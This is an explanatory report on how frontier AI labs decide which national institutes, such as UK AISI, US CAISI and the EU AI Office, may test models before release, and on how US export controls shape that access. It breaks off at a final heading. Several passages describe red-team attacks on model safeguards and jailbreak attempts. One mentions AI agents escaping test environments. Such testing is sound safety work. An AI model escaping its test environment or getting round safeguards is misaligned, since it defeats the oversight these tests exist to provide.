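# Why frontier AI labs give some national AI institutes access to models before release and not others

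## What pre-release access is and which institutes seek it

Pre-release access lets an outside body test an artificial intelligence model before its developer offers the model to customers or the public. A handful of governments have set up institutes that test frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Most of the companies that build these models, often called labs, are American, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The labs have given some national institutes early access and made others wait.

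On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and limited access to a group of partner organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which had no legal powers over Anthropic, tested the model and published its findings the following Monday. But European Union bodies could not test it, and European authorities had almost no visibility into the system, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Lucilla Sioli directs the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. On 6 May she told members of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not yielded access, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Her office was then three months away from gaining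 legal powers over Anthropic.

### Four kinds of access

Reporters use "access" for four arrangements that differ in timing and in who can refuse them: testing before release, use of a model in restricted release, inspection by a regulator under legal powers, and ordinary use after launch.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra "before public release", a Cabinet Office spokesperson confirmed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Testers want access before release because the developer can still act on what they find. They may also be able to test versions that customers never get. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the American institute models with reduced or removed safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping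 with dangerous requests.

In a restricted release, a lab gives a finished model to a chosen group of users, usually for cyber defence, without a general launch. In September 2026, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 had come out in June. A Commission spokesperson said that ENISA would not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). OpenAI had already given the agency its GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra models, as Newman reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

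A regulator with legal powers can inspect a model without the developer's invitation. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first binding requests for information in late August 2026, a few weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 of the EU AI Act and, if these prove insufficient, evaluate the model under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In early November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed this to reporters in Lisbon and added that the Commission could also open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She described receiving answers and incident reports,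 not a model to test.

After launch, a model is open to anyone for ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could measure the hacking skill of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without asking either developer, because the weights of both models (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. AISI found the models level with closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had put that gap at six to ten months.

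*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defence think tank RUSI, instead divides access by who receives it: governments, independent evaluators, or the defenders of computer systems. That grouping is useful for her subject, but it puts UK AISI and ENISA in the same class, and this report needs to explain the difference between them. Hurel also points out that the field has no shared understanding of what "adequate" access means. The EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that labs can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define the phrase.

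News reports often conflate testing a model before release with using one that is on restricted release. ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after it came out, while UK AISI lost the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before release. Business Standard reported the two events together, and a reader could easily conclude that the EU had overtaken the UK on access. ITPro wrote that UK AISI had access to "Claude Mythos 5 when it first launched in April", but April's model was Mythos Preview, and access at launch is different from the pre-release evaluation that the article was about.

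Other reports described access as granted when it had only been offered. When Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, The Next Web described the agency as the first EU institution to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for supplying the model to cyber defenders. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access at that point. More than three months of negotiation followed.

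People also mistake the use of restricted-release models for regulation. OpenAI's offer of GPT-5.5 Cyber to the Commission in May would let regulators monitor the model's deployment, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. But George Osborne, who led the talks for OpenAI, described the purpose as helping European institutions, utilities and infrastructure defend themselves.

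### When "before release" begins and ends

The period before release has no agreed start or end. For Mythos Preview, it can be reconstructed fairly exactly from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the lab's published report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's staff saw early signs in training that the model would be very capable, and for the first time they held a 24-hour internal review before letting employees use an early version widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Partners received the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and Anthropic decided not to make it generally available. The pre-release period therefore ended on 7 April if release means first supply to outsiders, but never ended if release means general launch.

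The model also changes during those weeks. Anthropic saves "snapshots" at various points in training and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so an institute that tests early may examine a different version from the one users later receive.

American and European rules differ on what counts as release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, covers models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. It provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The order therefore treats even a restricted release as a release. If the scheme had existed in the spring and Mythos Preview had passed the threshold, the government's window would have opened no earlier than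 8 March, twelve days after Anthropic's own staff began using the model, and closed on 7 April.

In EU law, the relevant event is a model's "placing on the market". Article 3(9) of the AI Act defines this as first making a model available on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free, as Freshfields summarises it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets the phrase broadly enough to include a model that a company runs only in-house, if the company depends on that use to supply its customers or if that use affects the rights of people in the Union. A model could therefore legally be on the EU market before anyone outside the company had used it. A model that a lab supplied only to a few American partners might never be placed on the EU market.

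Anthropic's own usage is closer to the American rule. The system card refers to the company's decision to "release the model to a small number of partners". The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company regarded 7 April as public deployment, because the system card discussed duties under Anthropic's safety policy that apply when it releases a more capable model.

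For comparing institutes, the most workable end point for pre-release access is the date the developer first supplies the finished model to outside users, because by then it has committed to a version. Some well-known cases do not clearly meet this test. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives no test dates. Anthropic wrote in the system card, dated 7 April, that "government organizations" had tested the model and that it had used the results in its risk assessment, but it did not name them. UK AISI was very probably one of them, though neither document confirms this. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October that UK AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Google had announced that model on 30 September, with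 restricted initial access, so his statement does not show whether the tests began before release.

### The institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It cannot compel a lab to submit a model. Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no licensing requirement, and it lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models pass the classified threshold.

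UK AISI dates from November 2023. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has over 100 technical staff. It too has no legal power to make companies share models, and only legislation could give it one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

The EU AI Office is the one regulator in the group. The European Commission set it up in 2024 inside its digital directorate, and since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and seek fines. ENISA, founded in 2004, is a separate agency that supports European cyber defence and does not enforce the AI Act.

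Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. In May 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its institute. Korea and Canada opened theirs in November 2024, Korea's in the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute and Canada's in the federal innovation ministry. Canada's institute shares the initials CAISI with the American one. All four carry out research or testing or issue guidance, and none can order a foreign lab to hand over a model.

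China has no single equivalent of other countries' national AI institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, but has no regulatory power. The Cyberspace Administration of China holds that power and registers generative AI services before they open to the Chinese public.

Hurel writes that labs are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The Japanese, Korean, Singaporean and Canadian institutes, like UK AISI, are not regulators, yet they have not had the same access as UK AISI.

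### How to judge evidence about motives

Labs rarely explain why they give one institute access and refuse another. Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation for withholding the latest Mythos model, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It also declined to comment on ENISA's access. A lab has reasons to keep quiet. Hurel observes that favoured status with the US government can bring commercial advantage, and that a company in dispute with Washington has little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request. A foreign institute denied a model could not tell from the decision alone whether the lab feared leaks, wanted to please officials or lacked the staff to support another round of tests.

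Published agreements and legal texts are the strongest evidence of what a government and a lab have committed to, but they seldom record what happened with a particular model. System cards are better for that because they give dates and describe tests, but the lab writes them and chooses whom to name.

Official letters come next, and they are most useful for establishing events. In September 2026 Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. His account of who had the model deserves weight because he is a named official answering to Parliament, but he did not address motive. Unnamed British officials, speaking to the Financial Times, saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold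 new AI models* reports both the letter and the officials' remark, but the remark deserves less weight.

Most of what the public knows about motives comes from unnamed officials, so the accounts are difficult to trust or dismiss. In September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. This can be consistent with the official's claim if American agencies finished reviewing Astra before UK AISI got access, but no public record confirms that they did.

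The anonymous report gained some support in October, when Narayan announced that the UK had worked with the US government "to retain access" for UK AISI to models before release. It would be odd for a minister to negotiate with Washington over something Washington did not control. He chose the word "retain" carefully, since ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Politico reported the request on 24 September and the Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, exactly 17 days later, so the figure probably measures the time between the two stories. There is no public record of how long UK AISI actually went without models.

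## How a lab and an institute arrange and run a test

Before an institute tests a model, it normally agrees general terms with the lab in a memorandum, a written agreement that is usually not legally binding. For each model, they then settle which version the institute will test, what access its staff will have and how long they will have to test it. The institute reports its findings to the lab, which may change the model or its safeguards before launch. Some of the findings later become public.

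### The memorandum

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, now US CAISI, announced the first American agreements, a memorandum with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. The institute would get access to each company's "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Sixteen companies, including these two, had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration. The memoranda went further by letting a government body examine the models, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

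UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's launch in June 2024 and shared the results with the American institute. Two months later, the American institute announced its own agreement with Anthropic.

On 5 May 2026 US CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also said it had renegotiated its two older agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025. A spokesperson confirmed that the two older partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

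Neither NIST nor the spokesperson explained which terms had changed, but the stated aims were different. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety risks and ways to reduce them. In 2026 it emphasised national security and a clear understanding in government of "the state of international AI competition". The 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had already helped test OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

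NIST put the centre's total at more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but did not say how many were pre-release tests. It gave the number directly after a sentence that covered testing before release, assessment after release and other research, so the total may include all three.

Signing a memorandum is a small commitment for a lab, which hands over nothing until a particular test begins. But it creates an expectation that the lab will share its next important model, and a lab that later refuses may have to explain why. The lab also gets one main contact in a government where several agencies may want to examine its models. In the US, CAISI has had that role under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

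### Companies without an announced agreement

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the five companies as every major American frontier lab, but this leaves out Meta. In June 2026 the New York Times reported that officials were pressing Meta to submit its models for review. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that this account rests on the newspaper's reporting, not on any official disclosure. A Meta spokesman, Francis Brennan, did confirm that the company had not yet signed an agreement, saying "we hope to sign the agreement soon" (Quartz, 2026). Neither side appears to have announced a signature since.

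Anyone could download the weights of Meta's Llama models and test them after release. Meta's Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, is closed, so without Meta's cooperation the government can test such a model only after launch and with the same access as an ordinary customer.

Meta and the chip maker Nvidia have no announced testing agreements, but both signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The accord, which is separate from the testing agreements, sets out voluntary commitments on safety practices, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. None of the five companies with testing agreements is Chinese or European.

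### Choosing the version

An institute learns most about the product customers will use by testing a late version of a model, but testing an early version leaves the lab more time to act on the findings. Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI access at several stages of development, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The institutes also tested successive versions of its classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get dangerous help from the model. For the newer voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

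When a lab shares an early version of a model, the test results may describe a model that no customer ever uses. The version of o1 that the American and British institutes received, for example, had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so the testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Even then, o1 solved 36% of UK AISI's "apprentice" level cyber challenges, while the best older model solved 46%. On UK AISI's software engineering tasks, o1 succeeded half the time, compared with 67% for the best older model. But o1 came first on a different set of 40 cyber challenges run by the American institute, solving 45% compared with 35% for the next best model.

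o1 may have been worse than its predecessors at some cyber and software tasks, or the institutes may have tested a weaker version of it. The testers warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions. The published scores may therefore understate the abilities of the version OpenAI released to customers on 5 December 2024.

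### Forms of access and what a tester can conclude from each

A tester with only the public interface has the same access as an ordinary user or an outside attacker. If the tester gets dangerous help from the model, other people could too, but a failed attempt may mean either that the safeguards are strong or that the tester needed more time or skill. This kind of access takes the lab almost no work to provide.

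Testing a version without safeguards shows how much harm the model could do if its protections failed. An ordinary model may refuse to answer a question about a dangerous subject, so testers can't tell whether it could have answered. Anthropic supplied models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so that testers could develop an attack on the least protected and then refine it against stronger defences. The unprotected versions also let testers score harmful answers precisely. But tests of these versions alone can't show whether a member of the public could get the same answers.

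Testers who know how the safeguards work can find out which part fails and why. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI also let the testers read the reasoning of the internal models that monitor conversations, and turned off certain protections so the testers could examine the rest separately. Anthropic gave government testers its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attempt came to succeeding.

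Inside knowledge makes testing faster, but it also makes the results harder to apply to the real world. UK AISI had technical details that real attackers would lack, and OpenAI had disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some weaknesses that UK AISI found would have been much harder for an outsider to discover. To judge the practical risk, a tester has to repeat the test with the protections restored. When UK AISI tested the complete system late in the project, finding a general way around its protections took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably catch someone who tried this on a real account.

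Internal documents let a tester compare a lab's safeguards with the lab's own rules. OpenAI shared its internal guidance on biological misuse. Anthropic shared its safeguards reports, a record of known weaknesses, and the criteria it uses to judge prohibited requests. An institute can use such documents to question the lab's whole argument that a model is safe to release, including its plans for monitoring and for responding to an attack. Anthropic wrote that the two institutes had done this and had identified areas where it might need more evidence. The documents are commercially sensitive and would help an attacker if they leaked.

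An institute that had a model's weights could run the model on its own computers, study its internal workings and retrain it to see whether hidden abilities emerge. It could also keep its test questions secret from the lab, which matters if they draw on classified information. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned handing over weights in its 2025 account. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's access as "in-depth", with non-public tools and details of safeguards, but does not mention weights either. The obvious reason for a lab to refuse is that the weights could be stolen.

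Classified testing makes the question of who controls the weights more pressing. A model can run in a classified environment only if someone installs it there. That could mean putting a copy on a government computer or using a secure system that the lab operates. NIST did not specify which in its announcement. In March 2026, US CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If these methods work, an institute might hide its questions from the lab while the lab keeps control of the weights.

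### The days or weeks of testing

The o1 evaluation was a short test tied to one launch. The institutes examined the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. They asked the model questions with known answers, set it multi-step tasks with software tools, and had scientific experts watch it work. The institutes described the access period only as "limited" and called their findings preliminary, because more time and resources could have changed their conclusions.

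UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took much longer. It began in May 2025 and lasted through two launches, ChatGPT Agent's in July and GPT-5's the following month. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to what the testers found. Anthropic described daily contact with the institutes during critical phases.

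A brief evaluation of abilities mainly requires the lab to supply a working model and answer technical questions. Repeated attacks on safeguards require engineers who can explain the system, change it and prepare it for another round, often while they are also getting a product ready for launch. The lab also gains more from the longer arrangement, because the testers come to know the system. Anthropic reported that sustained work uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations could find.

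### Reporting, fixing and publishing

The institutes gave OpenAI their findings on o1 before the model's release, so OpenAI had a chance to respond privately. The institutes published a summary on 18 December 2024, thirteen days after the release. It is not clear whether the findings led to any change.

According to the 2025 accounts, UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers. Anthropic patched several flaws, but in response to one attack it redesigned its safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

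A fix does not always require access before release. Labs can change many safeguards after launch, although eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* stressed the chance to change them beforehand. US CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, then attacked the version OpenAI released. It found two security flaws and combined them with another technique to get past the product's protections. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

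Early access matters more when a flaw takes a long time to fix or the release is hard to reverse. A company can update a filter on its own servers overnight, but redesigning a whole set of safeguards takes longer, and attackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

Publication can embarrass a lab. The o1 summary compared the model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's older models, and o1 did worse than the best of them on some tasks. But UK AISI withheld its biology findings, so the public received only the American ones.

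In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic posted their accounts on the same day, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and NIST referred readers to those posts for the details. The public therefore has the companies' version of which problems the institutes found and how well the companies responded. OpenAI's post included UK AISI's view that the full system had become substantially stronger, but the post was about the success of the collaboration.

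### What the agreements leave out

Nothing in the published descriptions allows an institute to block a release. NIST wrote of sharing information and encouraging "voluntary product improvements", and a lab can disagree with the findings and launch anyway. The US government can still stop a release through powers that don't come from a testing agreement. In June 2026 it used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company had strengthened their security, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

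The published descriptions set no minimum time for a test either. The newer federal scheme's 30 days are only a maximum, so a lab could presumably comply by delivering a model a few days before launch. The scheme's detailed rules might be more specific, but the White House had not published them as of 10 September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

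An institute also has no clear right to the next model. The 2024 phrase "major new models" is open to dispute, and NIST did not say who decides which models are major. Past cooperation doesn't guarantee access either. Anthropic let UK AISI test a model before release as early as June 2024, but it withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

US CAISI's future is uncertain too. It has no permanent basis in law, and by May 2026 Congress had not passed any of the bills that would provide one. That spring its director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lost his job after four days, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about his ties to the company. By November the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).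 A lab that agreed to share confidential information with a technical agency may now wonder who else will see it.

### Whether the labs benefit

Labs have three likely reasons to accept all this: the findings are useful, testing makes them look responsible, and cooperation pleases the government.

The evidence is strongest for the findings, because OpenAI and Anthropic both described specific weaknesses that the institutes discovered and the changes that followed. Government testers can also bring knowledge that private contractors may lack. Anthropic mentioned expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers operate. Nobody has measured how much the institutes add to the testing that labs already arrange. OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, and Anthropic pays members of the public to report flaws, so other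 testers might eventually have found some of the same problems.

The credibility a lab gains from testing is harder to value. Anthropic cites testing by both institutes as evidence that it keeps its voluntary commitments. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said rigorous testing was essential to building trust in advanced systems. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with UK AISI at the same time. In *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government*, Schwartz suggested that OpenAI would want a government "stamp of approval" before its competitors had one. That advantage has probably shrunk now that five companies have agreements. Nolan reported that smaller developers worry customers may come to prefer "government-approved" models from the large labs.

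Cooperation is also consistent with the regulation some labs want. OpenAI has argued for a single national safety regime in which the federal government leads testing and a stronger US CAISI carries it out. In August 2026 it asked the Trump administration to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the centre of cyber testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). A company that already works with those specialists would find such a regime easier to adapt to than a new regulator or different rules in each state.

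Cooperating on testing did not protect Anthropic from a dispute with the US government. In March 2026, about a year and a half after the company signed its first American testing agreement, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk because it would not relax its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement while two lawsuits against the government were unresolved. It may have valued the test findings enough to continue, or feared that withdrawing would make the dispute worse.

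OpenAI and Anthropic described meetings, custom versions and continuous technical support, but did not say how many staff or hours these took. Neither company mentioned delaying a launch because an institute needed more time, so delay looks more like a risk than a demonstrated problem in the tests of 2024 and 2025. The newer federal scheme could change that. During the review, the government would reportedly keep models in high-security environments, log access in detail and limit employees' use of them. Nolan took this to mean that a lab's own staff might lose some access to their model for up to 30 days.

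A lab probably has to do the most work the first time it works with an institute, when its engineers have to explain their systems and agree on secure ways to share them. A second test with the same team should be easier. With a new institute, the lab would have to repeat much of that initial work, and the institute may find many of the same flaws as the previous one. This would give labs a practical reason to stay with the institutes they know, even if they had no objection to the others.

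OpenAI came close to stating its criteria in 2025, when it described its partners as "allied governments" with deep expertise in machine learning, national security and measurement. But it was praising two institutes it had already chosen, so it may not have used these criteria to choose them. Canada, Japan and South Korea are also American allies, so a requirement to be an ally would not have excluded them by itself.

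## How the US government controls who sees American models

The US government can stop a test that an American lab and a foreign institute have agreed on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have to obey American law wherever their users are, and they typically run their models on servers in the United States. Foreign institutes have no comparable power over them. US officials used this power repeatedly during 2026, once through a legal order and otherwise mainly through requests that a company could in theory refuse.

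### What Washington can compel

Export controls are the government's strongest power. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also tell a single company, in a private letter, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Commerce has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A company that ignores one risks civil and criminal penalties.

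The rules also apply inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A lab could therefore need a licence to let its British engineers work on a model.

The law much less clearly covers someone who types questions into a model and reads the answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress have proposed a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests they thought it lacked that power.

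The government's best counterargument is that giving users access to a model might amount to handing over the technology if they can extract its abilities through distillation. In distillation, a rival asks a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. The rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it, so the possibility of extraction has not counted as a transfer before.

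The government's legal case for restricting a testing institute's access to a model depends on the kind of access. A lab that gave an institute its model's weights would probably be releasing technology, and Commerce would have a fairly strong case for restricting that. Its case would be weaker if the institute only queried the model over the internet. The rules exempt software that a company has already distributed widely, but a lab could hardly claim this exemption for a model that nobody outside the company has used.

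The government can pressure labs in other ways, but none of them lets it forbid an institute from testing a model. As a customer, it can write conditions into its contracts or buy from a competitor, though a company that objects to the conditions can give up the business. A security designation is harder to avoid. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, which threatened the company's defence work but did not oblige it to withhold a model from anyone.

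An informal request has no legal force, so its influence depends on what officials might do if the company refuses. Before June 2026, a lab might have doubted that the Commerce Department would use export controls against a chatbot.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the signing followed weeks of infighting over how restrictive the order's testing programme should be and how far it should be mandatory. Section 3 sets out the voluntary scheme the administration settled on for models with advanced cyber capabilities.

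Federal agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to build the scheme. They had to create a classified set of tests of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether each model meets that threshold after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still in development.

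If the model qualifies, the developer can give the federal government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model before everyone else so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. While the government has early access, rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property are supposed to protect the developer.

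The text printed in the Federal Register contains no reference to foreign governments or their institutes. It lists only American organisations as possible users of covered models: federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Officials could perhaps accept UK AISI as a trusted partner, and it would then receive a model after the federal government had finished. A lab could also argue that a confidential safety test is not a "release", so it may let UK AISI test a model during the same 30 days. The published text does not require a foreign tester to wait, but officials may have added such a rule to the detailed framework, which the White House has kept private.

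The order also gives US CAISI a small role. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. NIST, US CAISI's parent agency, only has to be consulted, through the commerce secretary. A lab with a US CAISI testing agreement may therefore face a separate review by agencies whose main work is intelligence and cyber defence.

Section 3 ends by saying that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits how officials can use section 3, but section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls. Commerce could therefore require a licence for two models ten days later without breaking the terms of the order.

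The scheme is voluntary, and the order contains no penalties for companies that stay out. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warned that those companies might be less likely to win government contracts or become trusted partners. In her RUSI commentary, Hurel asked whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was just the period that could be negotiated. She also contrasted the secret threshold with the EU's powers, which are based on a published law.

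### The June directive

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards that made it suitable for the general public. A smaller group received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

On 12 June, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic, with immediate effect, to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

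The letter followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told officials that an Amazon researcher had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic disputed the danger, describing the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It claimed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, noted that at least one security researcher who saw the original work considered it defensive research and not a jailbreak, and that most of the public account came from people with a stake in the matter.

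Pre-release testing did not stop the US government from restricting Fable 5 over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had joined UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff in attacking the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in the weeks before launch. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of prohibited help.

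Lutnick's letter rested on two legal provisions. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns military and intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that worries about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but found no precedent for using the second provision against every foreigner. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

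The directive's definition of a foreign person covered organisations as well as individuals, so Anthropic would have needed a licence before UK AISI could use either model again. A second letter, on 26 June, changed the rules for Mythos 5 only. It allowed named partners to use the model, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. British government testers apparently still could not use Mythos 5, even though British employees of those partners could.

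Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments Anthropic had accepted. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. In AI research, the word usually means that a model behaves as its developers or users intend, but Lutnick used it to mean something closer to national advantage.

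The directive covered far more than testing and ended quickly. But it showed every American lab that Commerce would act within hours, on evidence the company had only partly seen, and that the company would probably comply before a court could rule.

### From GPT-5.6 to partner lists

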